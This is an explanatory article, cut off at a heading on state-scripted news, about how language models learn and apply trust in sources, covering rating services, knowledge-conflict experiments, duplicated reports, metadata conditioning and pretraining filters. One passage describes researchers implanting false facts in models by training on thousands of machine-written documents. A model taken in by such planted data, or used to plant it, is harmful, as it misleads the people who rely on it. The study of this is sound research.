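# How language models judge which sources to trust

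## What it means for a model to trust a source

A language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Well-known assistants such as Claude, GPT and Gemini run on language models. People ask them about history, medicine and the news, where sources often contradict each other, so the answer depends partly on which sources the model relies on. Source trust is the effect of a claim's origin on how much a model relies on that claim.

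A model trusts a newspaper to the extent that putting the newspaper's name above a claim makes the model more likely to answer with that claim. Researchers can measure this effect without assuming that the model holds opinions. A model's source prior, which in most cases nobody set deliberately, is how believable the model treats a source as being before it takes the particular claim into account.

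People depend on source priors too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) gives the circulation of the blood and the geography of the world as examples of things that people know because others told them, without having observed them. The entry sets out a default rule that, in normal conditions, it is correct to accept what a speaker asserts unless there is some special reason to object. A driver who asks a stranger for directions can rarely check the answer, but few strangers lie about directions, so the rule works well enough.

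A rule that entitles a hearer to believe what a speaker says stops working when two speakers disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a philosophy paper on how laypeople should choose between rival authorities, points out that the rule would entitle the hearer to believe each speaker, though nobody can be entitled to believe both. The hearer therefore has to know something about the speakers. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help: the rivals' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials and other experts' assessments of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

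On nearly every subject, a model is in the layperson's position, but with less to go on. Goldman suggests that a small child can see the furry cat that an adult is talking about, and so learns early that people mostly talk about things they know. A model that learns from text can't compare words with what it sees in this way. Developers do train models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check, and many models take in images, but on who won a battle in 1640 or whether a drug works, a model has only other people's reports. It has to weigh them somehow, even if it just goes with the version that appeared more often.

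### Where trust can enter

Training begins with pretraining, the largest stage. Developers gather web pages, academic papers, code and other documents into a corpus, and the model learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the corpus for the Allen Institute for AI's open model family of the same name contained 5.9 trillion tokens. Writers in such a corpus cite some outlets as authorities and mock others, and a model that learns to predict their sentences well will also learn which outlets get which treatment.

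Developers also build judgments about sources into the corpus before training. They commonly run web pages through a quality filter, a program that decides which documents to include. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes one that scores every document on factual accuracy, along with grammar, depth and several other qualities, and keeps only those with a high combined score. Repeating a source also gives it more weight. In one of the data mixes described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the developers repeated the Wikipedia data four times, though their reasons may have had nothing to do with trusting Wikipedia.

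Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers show the model sample conversations, adjust it towards answers that people or other models rated higher, and often write rules for it to follow. The ratings can affect which sources the model trusts. If raters prefer answers that rely on a public health agency, the model will rely on public health agencies more, whether or not anyone intended it.

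After training, two more things can affect which sources a model trusts. The first is retrieval, in which software searches the web or a document store while the model is answering and adds the results to its input. The search engine selects the pages, and the model chooses between them when they disagree. Researchers call a disagreement between two texts in a model's input a knowledge conflict, and many experiments on source trust create one deliberately. The second is the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before every conversation. A developer can add "prefer primary sources" there without retraining the model.

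### Accuracy, reputation, leaning and frequency

"Reliable source" can refer to several properties that are often correlated. Accuracy is how often a source's claims are true. Reputation is how accurate people believe it to be. Political leaning is where its coverage falls between left and right. Frequency is how much of the corpus comes from the source or repeats it.

Goldman distinguishes accuracy from reputation in individual experts. A reputational expert is someone widely believed to be an expert, whether or not they are one. This distinction matters more for a model, because its corpus contains many explicit statements about sources' reputations but few about their accuracy. Accuracy also varies by subject. Goldman defines expertise within a domain, and a newspaper can likewise be excellent on the local courts but very unreliable on nutrition.

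Popularity is also a poor guide to accuracy. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) studied 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, as classified by the rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check. Fifteen of the misinformation sites were among the 10,000 most visited domains on the web. Among sites with a robots.txt file, which lists the automated visitors a site's owner will accept, 60.0% of the reputable sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, up from 23% in September 2023, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. These figures measure permissions rather than the contents of any training corpus, crawlers can ignore the file, and quality filters favour reputable sites. Still, the difference is a reason to expect a claim's frequency in training data to become a less reliable guide to its accuracy.

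It is easy to mix political leaning into a measure of trustworthiness without noticing. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues admitted a site to their reputable list only if it had high marks for factual reporting and a label of pro-science, least biased, left-centre or right-centre. This excluded sites further to the left or right, however accurate they were. That is a defensible way to build a clean comparison group, but a model trained on the list would learn to judge sources partly by their politics as well as by their accuracy.

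Several organisations publish curated ratings, meaning scores or labels that people give to sources by stated criteria. The best known do not all rate the same thing:

- NewsGuard, a company whose journalists score news sites out of 100, rates reliability and not political leaning.
- Media Bias/Fact Check rates both, with separate labels for factual reporting and for leaning.
- Ad Fontes Media rates both, and plots outlets on a chart with reliability on one axis and leaning on the other.
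- AllSides rates political leaning only, so a "center" label there is no promise of accuracy.
- Wikipedia's list of "perennial sources" records what its editors have concluded about reliability, for the purpose of deciding what articles may cite.

### What a model states and what it picks

One way to measure how much a model trusts a source is to ask it, which gives a stated rating. Another is to give the model conflicting claims from different sources and see which it uses, which gives a revealed preference. The two measures may not match.

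Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, checked this on 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They gave each model two tables about an invented person, building or event that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. They recorded the probability of each answer with no sources shown, then attributed the tables to invented sources (a government registry, say, and a social media user) and recorded it again. The revealed preference is the change:

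preference for A's source = P(answer A, with sources) − P(answer A, without sources)

So if naming the registry raises its answer from 50% to 70%, the preference is 20 percentage points. The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of the 195 combinations of model and source pair, the stated preference matched the direction of the behaviour but was stronger. In 38, the stated preference was significantly reversed. For instance, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B favoured younger people's claims over older people's when resolving conflicts, but rated older people as more credible when asked. The models' stated preferences also agreed with each other more than their behaviour did. One plausible explanation is that a direct question brings out the conventional view of who is credible, which appears in all their training data.

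These are fairly small models from 2024 and 2025, answering without step-by-step reasoning, so the 38 in 195 is not an estimate for a current assistant. A related gap appears in somewhat newer models. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on workplace message threads in which four sources gave conflicting estimates. In some threads the lone dissenter backed its estimate with impossible statistics, such as a confidence interval dozens of times too narrow for the sample. When Opus 4.5 was shown only that interval and told to review it, it identified the flaw every time, though it did much worse on a subtler flaw in a marketing example. In the threads, Opus 4.5's own estimate moved 67% of the way from the other sources' figure towards the dissenter's when the dissenter's statistics were impossible, and 68% when they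 were valid.

The model apparently responded to whether the source sounded like a careful analyst. Pradhan and Goley borrow a distinction from psychology between vigilance about who is speaking and vigilance about whether what they say holds together. The models were capable of the second kind but mostly did not use it. System prompts helped, but imprecisely. A checklist naming the exact statistical errors to look for cut the dissenter's influence on Opus 4.5 by 39 points when the statistics were impossible, but also by 18 points when they were fine. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism, which seems a little harsh because the dissenter lost more influence when the statistics were bad, though a careful source still lost some.

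### How much agreement is worth

In simple cases, a model with good source priors should use them by following Bayes' rule. It should start with the odds that the answer is yes before any evidence, then multiply them by how much more likely the evidence is if the answer is yes than if it is no.

Source A is right 90% of the time and source B 60% of the time. On a yes/no question with even odds at the start, A answers yes and B answers no. If the truth is yes, A is right and B is wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If the truth is no, A is wrong and B is right, which has probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The odds are therefore 6 to 1 in favour of A's answer, which gives it a probability of about 86%.

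If three sources like B each look into the question independently and disagree with A, the two probabilities become 0.9 × 0.4³ = 0.0576 and 0.1 × 0.6³ = 0.0216, and the probability that A's answer is correct falls to 73%. But if the three merely copied one report, they count as a single source, and each calculation includes the factor for B only once.

| Who opposes A | Odds for A's answer | Probability |
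|---|---|---|
| One B-type source | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Three independent B-type sources | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| Six independent B-type sources | 0.8 to 1 | 44% |
| Three outlets that copied one B-type report | 6 to 1 | 86% |

The comparison is easier in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, where 0 means even odds and evidence adds up instead of multiplying. A contributes 2.20 and each independent B contributes 0.41 in the opposite direction, so it takes six independent Bs to outweigh A. Copies of a single B add no further evidence, so no number of them can outweigh A.

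Goldman proves the general version. When a second person agrees with a first, the agreement multiplies the odds by

P(second agrees, given that the first believes it and it is true) ÷ P(second agrees, given that the first believes it and it is false)

A guru's blind follower agrees whether the guru's claim is true or false, so Goldman's ratio is 1 and the follower's agreement adds no evidence. The same holds for a follower who agrees only 40% of the time, if that rate doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument needs an illegitimate assumption. Either way, Goldman's ratio gives some weight to careful copying. An editor who drops doubtful wire stories is more likely to reprint a true story than a false one, so the reprint is some evidence that the story is true.

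Most real cases fall between copying and independence. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated exactly how many independent reports a set of agreeing reports is worth when each is right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three when their errors are independent, about 1.7 when the correlation between errors is 0.3, about 1.3 when it is 0.6, and one when the reports are copies. They then gave models the reports with full details of how they depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reproduced the two middle values almost exactly. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model running with its reasoning switched off, counted three copies as about 2.9 reports. When the errors were independent, telling the models to count each source only once made Opus and Sol do worse, because they followed the instruction and discarded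 good evidence.

So the best current models can do the arithmetic when they are told how the sources depend on each other, but news articles don't come with that information. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet, mostly through wire services, shared ownership and syndication. They also gave four models false claims about invented people. Phi4, a 14-billion-parameter model, accepted 21% of the claims when it saw one report of each, and 90% when it saw three identical reports from different outlets. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 64% to 76%, a rise too small to be sure of, and accepted none when a note explained that the three reports were reprints of one story. When the three reports were worded differently, it accepted every claim without a note and 36% with a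 note that they were rewrites.

In the older models that Schuster and colleagues tested, showing a social media user's table twice under the same username was enough to overturn the usual preference for a government source. Listing two users above a single table barely changed that preference, so the repeated text mattered more than the number of people behind it.

Even a cleverer model couldn't always tell from the reports alone which ones are independent. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, imagines three analysts who predict that a firm will default, one from its accounts, one from bank payment data and one from interviews with suppliers. Three others make the same prediction with different and detailed arguments, all of which come from a single credit-rating report. Bara proves that identical sets of reports can come from separate evidence or from a single source, and that the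 two cases call for different conclusions. So no rule can always reach the right conclusion without information about where the reports came from.

The model rarely gets that information in pretraining. Developers do remove near-duplicate documents from the corpus, usually by comparing short runs of words. Metales and colleagues tested such a detector on news stories. It caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 versions that language models had reworded.

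## How training teaches a model which sources are useful

Documents in a pretraining corpus are rarely labelled for reliability, but the corpus contains indirect evidence of it because some documents help to predict others. A model that has learned from an encyclopedia's article on Cleopatra will be better at predicting history books, quizzes and museum websites about her. Learning from a forum post that places her in Norway won't help with those predictions and may make them worse. Pretraining adjusts the model to predict better, so it could in principle make the model learn more from encyclopedias than from forums, even without reliability labels.

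*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with invented sources. Its main experiments used Pythia-2.8B, an open model that had already gone through ordinary pretraining. The model has 2.8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

### Two random strings as sources

The researchers took 4,000 famous people from a database and wrote six questions about each, on gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. They replaced every name with a random alias, so "What did Cleopatra do?" became "What did xyz do?" Separate documents, called definitions, linked the aliases to the names. In the definition "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", for example, "qwerty" is a label standing in for a source. The labels were also random strings, so the model couldn't have learned anything about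 them beforehand.

Further training then had two stages. In stage 1, definitions under one label were always right. If a definition linked xyz to Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". Definitions under another label were always wrong. One might link abc to Socrates, while the answers to questions about abc fitted someone else. In stage 2, the training data contained only definitions of new people, under these two labels and a new third one. All of these definitions were true, and no questions came with them, so nothing in stage 2 could reward the model for preferring one label.

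| People | Stage 1 training | Stage 2 training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Definitions under the reliable label, with questions that agree | None |
| 1,000 | Definitions under the unreliable label, with questions that contradict them | None |
| 800 | Questions only | None |
| 320 | None | True definitions under the reliable label |
| 320 | None | True definitions under the unreliable label |
| 320 | None | True definitions under a brand-new label |
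| 240 | None | None (tested for comparison) |

After stage 2, the researchers asked the model about the new people. It did better on people whose definitions carried the reliable label than on those with the unreliable label. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the difference as small but significant. It held over 20 runs, each with fresh labels, aliases and groupings.

During training, the model predicted the text of definitions under both labels about equally well, so it hadn't simply skipped those labelled unreliable. But it used them less when it answered questions. When the researchers asked directly, "What is the name of xyz?", the model got fewer answers right overall, but the gap between the labels was wider.

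The researchers call this implicit meta-learning. It is meta-learning because stage 1 changed how the model learned in stage 2, and implicit because the change came from ordinary training, not from a procedure designed to produce it.

In this experiment, a definition counted as right if it agreed with the answers elsewhere in the training data, so training rewarded consistency, which isn't quite the same as truth. For the same reason, a model could learn to trust a source that repeats a popular myth. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories or misunderstandings could support each other in this way. If no label marks an error, the model also has no cue for discounting it.

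### When the labels matter

Real sources are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the researchers also varied how well the labels predicted accuracy. When each label was right half the time, the model treated them the same. As one label became more reliable and the other less, the model distinguished between them more.

At 95% reliability, false definitions under the mostly reliable label now influenced the model more than true definitions under the mostly unreliable one, even though the model had also trained on answers that contradicted the false definitions. Five answers such as "male" and "Europe" aren't enough to identify a name, but the result is still a little worrying because it suggests that a model can absorb the occasional errors of a source that is nearly always right.

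A much smaller experiment suggests the opposite. The researchers trained a tiny model from scratch on a puzzle about numbers, with no language pretraining, and found a weak but statistically solid version of the effect. When they gave this model more direct evidence, in the form of more training questions about each item, it reached about 99% accuracy and the definitions stopped making any difference.

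The effect also grew with model size. In the Pythia family, it first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. Part of the reason may be that a model has to know who Socrates was before it can use a definition that mentions him. The effect also appeared in Llama 2 7B, the larger GPT-Neo models and an image-recognition network, but the results were less clear for T5-3B, which has a different design. The trend suggests that larger models would show more of the effect, but all the models tested are tiny by the standards of a 2026 assistant.

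The model learned to favour the reliable label when the person's name came last in the definition, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", but the effect mostly vanished when the name came earlier. This fits the reversal curse, a known weakness in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A. The dependence on word order also makes it harder to predict what happens with real attributions, because news writers sometimes put the source before the claim and sometimes after it.

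In one control, the researchers placed each definition directly before the question, so the model could read it while answering. This setup is much closer to what happens when an assistant reads search results. The model learned to rely on definitions with the reliable label and ignore those with the unreliable one, and it carried this over to new people. A history of reliable and unreliable labels can therefore affect both how much a model absorbs during training and how much it relies on a text it reads while answering.

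### Choosing between TechNews and BusinessNews

Each alias in the experiment above had only one definition, so no two sources disagreed about the same person. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) studied sources that do disagree. They invented 60 chatbots and had two fictitious outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, describe each one differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained descriptions with no outlet attached, which matched one outlet's account or the other's. The researchers trained the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on all of this, then asked it what the other 20 chatbots did.

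| How often the unattributed descriptions matched TechNews | How often GPT-3 gave TechNews's description of a new chatbot |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

These effects are large. In the last row neither outlet is better, and 60% is close to chance given the variation between runs. In the 75% row, GPT-3 went with TechNews 92% of the time. That is reasonable if the model has to give a single answer, because someone who knows only that TechNews is right three times out of four and BusinessNews once in four should go with TechNews every time. The model's confidence in the answer should be about 75%, but the experiment didn't measure that.

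The task was also easy, since GPT-3 only had to repeat the right description. When Berglund and colleagues tried to get GPT-3 to behave as the more reliable outlet had described, their early results were inconclusive.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) proposes that both experiments' results come from abduction, which means inferring the hypothesis that best explains what one has seen. If TechNews is reliable, unattributed descriptions should agree with it, and they do, so the model behaves as though TechNews is reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider a similar account of their own results, in which the model learns that one label means something like "this is true" and the other "this is false". They find this account insightful but don't accept it as an explanation, because they couldn't have predicted the results from it. Stage 2 contained no questions, so training there didn't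 push the model to apply the labels' meanings.

One of their results fits that account badly. On the question "What is the name of xyz?", the model did better with definitions under the new label than with definitions under the reliable one. If stage 1 had taught it that the reliable label means "true", it should have done better with the reliable label. The researchers say they are unsure how to explain this. When they combined the two stages into one, the model did do better with the reliable label.

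In the two-stage version, at least on that question, the experiment doesn't show that a model gives extra trust to a source with a good record. Both familiar labels did worse than an unfamiliar one, and the unreliable label did worst. Perhaps a label becomes tied to the people it first appeared with, which would make it harder to attach to new ones, but nobody has tested that.

### What changes inside the model

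Krasheninnikov and colleagues examined two possible mechanisms, which could both be at work. One concerns how training changes the parameters. For any document, the gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that describes how the model's prediction error on that document would change if each parameter changed slightly. Training moves the parameters a small step against the gradient. Suppose the step comes from a definition. Its effect on a related question is then approximately

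error on question after the step ≈ error before − step size × (definition's gradient · question's gradient)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. If the sum is positive, learning the definition also improves the answer. If it is zero, the model learns the definition as a string of text and gets no better at the question.

The hypothesis is that stage 1 aligns the gradients of definitions under the reliable label with the gradients of their questions, so that each later definition under that label helps more with questions the model hasn't seen. The researchers measured this alignment on the stage 2 people before the model had trained on any of their definitions, and the gradients were better aligned for the reliable label.

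The researchers suspected that the cause was a known side effect of the usual training method, which updates the parameters after each small batch of documents. This method tends to move a model towards parameter values at which different batches produce similar updates, and the tendency is stronger when batches are small. As predicted, the label effect weakened as the researchers raised the batch size, and it practically disappeared when nearly all the data went into one batch. But larger batches also made the models worse at everything, so this test is weak evidence for the explanation. The better alignment is well supported, but its cause is still unknown.

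Under the other proposed mechanism, selective retrieval, the model stores definitions slightly differently depending on their label and learns to look up mainly those stored the way reliable ones are. If the model checked a definition's label while answering, its internal activity at that moment should show some sign of the label. The researchers looked for one with linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal numbers. In the standard set-up, the probes couldn't identify which label an alias's definition had carried, or even whether the alias had a definition. They succeeded when the alias came before the label.

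The failed probes suggest that the model learned less of the definition during training because it came from a bad source, rather than identifying the source and discounting the definition when it answers. If large models work the same way, telling one to ignore an outlet would help with articles in its input but would have little effect on facts it had learned from that outlet in training.

### Real names and real addresses

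Krasheninnikov and colleagues left it to future work to reproduce their effect with the kind of data that real models train on, and no such replication seems to have appeared. The closest later test found no effect. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers implanted false facts in models by training them on thousands of machine-written documents. One version of the documents attributed the claims to well-known and credible people and institutions, another attributed them to believable but fictional ones, and a third removed every affiliation. The models believed the false fact to the same extent in all three cases. Replacing technical language with plain language did weaken belief on some tests, though the rewriting also made the documents more generic. It mattered more that the documents were consistent with each other and stated the fact directly.

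This counts against the idea that pretraining has already taught models to absorb more from famous institutions. But the set-up gave source credibility little chance to matter. A typical run used 40,000 documents that all supported the same false fact, and none that contradicted it. That much repetition could easily hide the effect of a moderate difference in trust.

Ordinary pretraining also discards much of the information that a model would need to learn about sources. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, note that developers routinely strip out each document's source, author and date, leaving only the text. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy for language models, adds that models often don't see several documents together during training, let alone several on the same subject. The model is left to learn from the style of the writing and the names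 that writers mention. However, *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that models' preferences don't match how often an outlet appears alongside the phrase "journalistic standards".

What happens if developers put the source back? Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, placed a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" in front of each document for the first 90% of pretraining. They didn't train the model to predict the address, only to predict the document that followed it. For the last 10% they removed the addresses, so that the model would also work without them. (Without that final phase, its average score on ordinary tests fell to 50.3, well below the 55.7 of a model that had never seen an address.)

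A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained in this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 over ten tests. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so adding the addresses reduced the data needed by a third. The researchers saw improvements at four model sizes, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, with one training run for each.

After such training, putting a web address in the prompt changes the model's answers. With no worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 54.7% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Its score fell to 53.6% when the address of the forum 4chan preceded the questions, and rose to 60.9% with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster. This could be source trust, if the model has learned that reference sites give better answers than forums, or the model may only have learned that trivia sites contain many quiz questions.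 An address that the researchers made up, factquizmaster.com, also raised the score, though the model could not have learned from the corpus that a site of that name was reliable.

A model can sound like a good source without being accurate, as an example from Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi shows. They gave one of their own models, which had also trained with web addresses, the words "Paris is known for". They put an address before those words and amplified its influence. With the address of Medical Xpress, a medical news site, the model wrote about 150 years of medical excellence and listed discoveries including insulin and the X-ray, neither of which was made in Paris. With Reddit's address, it wrote about food and nightlife.

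### Trust or just grouping?

The model may have needed a third less data for reasons other than learning to trust some addresses more than others. Gao and colleagues ran two comparisons that narrow the possibilities. They replaced each address with a random string, always using the same string for the same site, and got the same average score, 56.7. Then they replaced the addresses with short topics written by another model, such as "technology leader biography", and got 56.6.

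The random strings aren't evidence against learned trust, because a random string still identifies the site, and the experiments with definitions gave Pythia only random strings. The topics are a bigger problem, because documents on the same topic can differ in reliability. A technology leader's biography, for example, can come from an excellent newspaper or from the leader's own publicist. If sorting documents by topic helps as much as naming their source, most of the benefit of naming the source may come from sorting.

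Gao and colleagues suggest two explanations and don't choose between them. The model may learn to prioritise documents from useful sources or topics, or it may better organise what it learns without learning which sources or topics are useful.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi tested which information helps by training models with 1.5 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a large open collection of web pages. With full web addresses in front of the documents, a model needed only 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. This advantage appeared only when each test question followed five worked examples. Without examples, the two models scored almost the same, at 46.9 and 46.7. Adding whole-number quality scores or topics from a fixed list didn't help. The researchers also couldn't reproduce the benefit of Gao and colleagues' schedule, perhaps because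 they used different data and a different testing system.

A follow-up paper, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that quality scores and topics do help when they are detailed enough. The table gives average scores on nine tests after the same amount of training.

| Text in front of each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Site name only | 47.2 |
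| Only the part after the site name | 46.9 |
| Quality score, two digits | 47.3 |
| Quality score, whole number | 46.6 |
| Topic and format, described freely | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, from a fixed list | 46.7 |
| Five blank tokens, the same for every document | 47.1 |

The whole-number scores carried little information because FineWeb-Edu had already dropped every page with a rounded score below 3, leaving only 3, 4 and 5 as possible values.

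The site name alone produced about half the improvement that the full address did, so the source's identity does seem to be useful. *MAPLE* (2026), a study of models trained on news, suggests the same, though it lists the outlet's identity as only one part of an address that might help, along with country codes and regional domains.

The row with five blank tokens is the strangest, because those tokens carry no information about any document, yet they recovered some of the benefit. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues found that the model's attention to them differed between documents of high and low quality, so the model may have been using them to store information about the document. If so, a model can pick up something like quality from the text alone, without a label. The researchers also found that models trained with addresses carried more information internally about a document's quality and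 its author's style. "Quality" here means the FineWeb-Edu score, which measures how educational a page is, not whether it is true.

None of these studies gave a model conflicting claims from two different addresses to see which it believed. They measured general knowledge and reasoning, where better organisation would help just as much as better judgment about sources. A more direct test would combine the two lines of work by pretraining a model with real addresses, teaching it new facts under the addresses of good and bad sites, and comparing how much it learned from each. Until someone does that, most of the evidence that large models learn trust this way comes from small models and invented sources.

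### Filters that rank sources before training

A quality filter limits what a model can learn from a source by removing pages before training. To build the filter for the FineWeb-Edu dataset, for example, developers had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large general-purpose model, score more than 400,000 web pages from 0 (not educational) to 5 (highly educational). Running that model over the whole web would have cost too much, so they trained a much simpler program to imitate its scores. They used this program to score every page, rounded the results to whole numbers, and kept the pages that scored 3 or higher.

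The filter therefore drops a page that scores 2.4 but keeps pages that score 2.6 and 4.9 alike, each as a full document. DCLM-Baseline, another widely used collection, also uses an automatic classifier, a program called fastText that selects the pages it rates as high quality. Gao and colleagues used mostly that collection to train their models with web addresses.

FineWeb-Edu's filter favours whatever the Llama model rated as educational. A page written like a lesson therefore has a good chance of getting in, while a council's minutes or a short wire report might be left out even if accurate. A clear, well-organised explanation of something false might get in, because nobody instructed the Llama model to check facts. The simpler program is even less able to check them, since it learned only to predict the Llama model's scores.

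The filter scores pages without using a site's reputation, but it can still end up ranking sites. Pages from the same site tend to resemble each other, so some sites will lose most of their pages and others very few. Gao and colleagues cite work by Wettig and others which found that quality filtering changes the mix of topics and formats in a corpus, even when nobody intends it to. Gao and colleagues also counted where the documents in DCLM-Baseline came from, and found that the most common 0.2% of web domains supplied about 42% of the text. This partly reflects the size of those sites, but it means that a small number of sites have a great deal of influence on what the model learns.

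A filter's quality scores can have little to do with accuracy. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) studied the kind of filter OpenAI had used for GPT-3, which selected web pages that resembled Wikipedia, books and other favoured text. They found that its scores didn't match the factual reliability of news sources. Among articles from American high school newspapers, it gave higher scores to those from larger schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas. Filters have changed a lot since then, and educational value is a more sensible criterion than resemblance to Wikipedia, but it still doesn't test whether a page is accurate.

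Even a filter that removed every unreliable page could leave a model worse at judging sources. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments, the model learned to tell the labels apart because one had a worse record than the other, and it treated them the same when their records were equal. A model trained only on good sources would have little from which to learn the difference between good and bad ones, and might first encounter bad sources in search results while answering a question.

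## Consistent falsehoods and state-coordinated news in training text

In the experiments with labelled definitions, a label marked which documents to discount. Many false claims in a real corpus spread without any sign of where they started. A model may still resist such a claim if it fits badly with the rest of the corpus, but it has much less protection against falsehoods that are consistent with each other.

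### Random errors and consistent errors

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested this with mathematics, where nobody disputes which answers are right. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. The two kinds of solution looked alike, and nothing labeled them as correct or wrong.

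In one corpus, the errors were random. One solution might simplify 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15, and the next would contain an unrelated error. In another corpus, all the wrong solutions to one type of problem followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, so anyone who knew the rule could predict every wrong answer of that type.

To measure which solutions a model preferred, Krestnikov listed every wrong answer that his program could have generated for a problem, then calculated the correct answer's share of the probability:

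share = P(correct answer) ÷ [P(correct answer) + sum of P(each possible wrong answer)]

The corpus has one correct and one wrong solution per problem, so a model that only reproduced those frequencies would score 50%. A score above 50% means the model favours correct answers.

Earlier work usually compared the correct answer with a single wrong one, which makes the preference for the truth look larger than it is. Suppose a problem has twelve possible wrong answers and the model can't tell which one the corpus used. Even with no preference for the truth, it will assign 50% to the correct answer and about 4% to each wrong one. The correct answer then easily wins every one-to-one comparison, but only because the wrong answers split the other 50%.

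An 86-million-parameter model trained on random errors gave the correct answers a share of 59.0%. When Krestnikov counted only the wrong answer that the corpus contained, the share rose to 77.6%, and the model ranked the correct answer above that wrong one in 87.4% of pairs. These one-to-one tests overstate the preference three- or fourfold, measured from the 50% baseline.

The model did not prefer correct answers to answers that followed a consistent false rule. The correct answers' share was 48.8%, or 49.3% when Krestnikov compared only answers of equal length, because shorter answers automatically get slightly more probability. On this corpus, models with fewer than 86 million parameters did not prefer correct answers even to random errors. On a second corpus, from a different generator, the preference for correct answers over random errors appeared at 12 million parameters and reached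 59.4% at 86 million.

The contrast held in larger models with a newer design (418 million to 3.08 billion parameters) on problems that weren't in their training data.

| How the corpus chose its wrong answers | Share on the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By one false rule | 49.3–50.7% |
| From ten possible errors, picked by a digit in the problem | 43.1–44.7% |
| No wrong answers, for comparison | 96.4–99.0% |

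In the third row, the errors vary, but the last digit of one number in the problem determines which error appears, so a model can learn to predict it. The correct answer's share then drops below 50%. The models may only have been less sure of the correct answers, without coming to prefer the false ones. The correct answer still got more probability than the particular wrong answer in the corpus.

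So these models resisted errors they couldn't predict but not errors they could learn, with one exception. When a consistent rule spoiled only the first multiplication in each solution and left the later steps correct, the models slightly favoured the truth (55.6% at 86 million parameters). Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. He has also withdrawn the theory behind his title, that models favour the truth more strongly the harder the false system is to compress. Both experiments he designed to show this turned out to measure something else.

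Frequency matters a great deal when errors are consistent. Models ranked the false answer higher in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. Comparing answers one to one is fair here because a single rule allows only one wrong answer. Random errors did worse, even when in the majority. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct answers kept a share of 36.1%, compared with the 20% that frequency alone would have given them.

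Krestnikov also tried ordinary prose, consistently replacing names in Wikipedia paragraphs so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on a mixture of true and altered paragraphs picked the true version of a new paragraph 46% to 49% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

These are small models, and he makes no claims about commercial ones, but the distinction between random and consistent errors also applies to real text. A hundred people who misremember the year of a treaty will mostly give different wrong years, while a hundred newspapers that a ministry tells to print the wrong year will all print the same one.

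### Style as a substitute for a label

Krestnikov kept the style of the correct and wrong solutions the same. On the web, style might affect which claims a model treats as true, and he cites two 2024 studies on this. Joshi and colleagues proposed that models learn a "truthful persona" by grouping writers who are usually right, based on recognisable habits they share, and treating other writers with those habits as likely to be right too. Li and colleagues found that when training documents conflict, models tend to follow the more formal and better presented ones.

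Either tendency would let a model estimate how reliable a source is without knowing its name. This would probably help the model discount a careless forum post, but it would help less with official news, which professionals write in formal prose with repeated phrases. A model that relies on formality might trust that news more.

### Scripted news in a Chinese corpus

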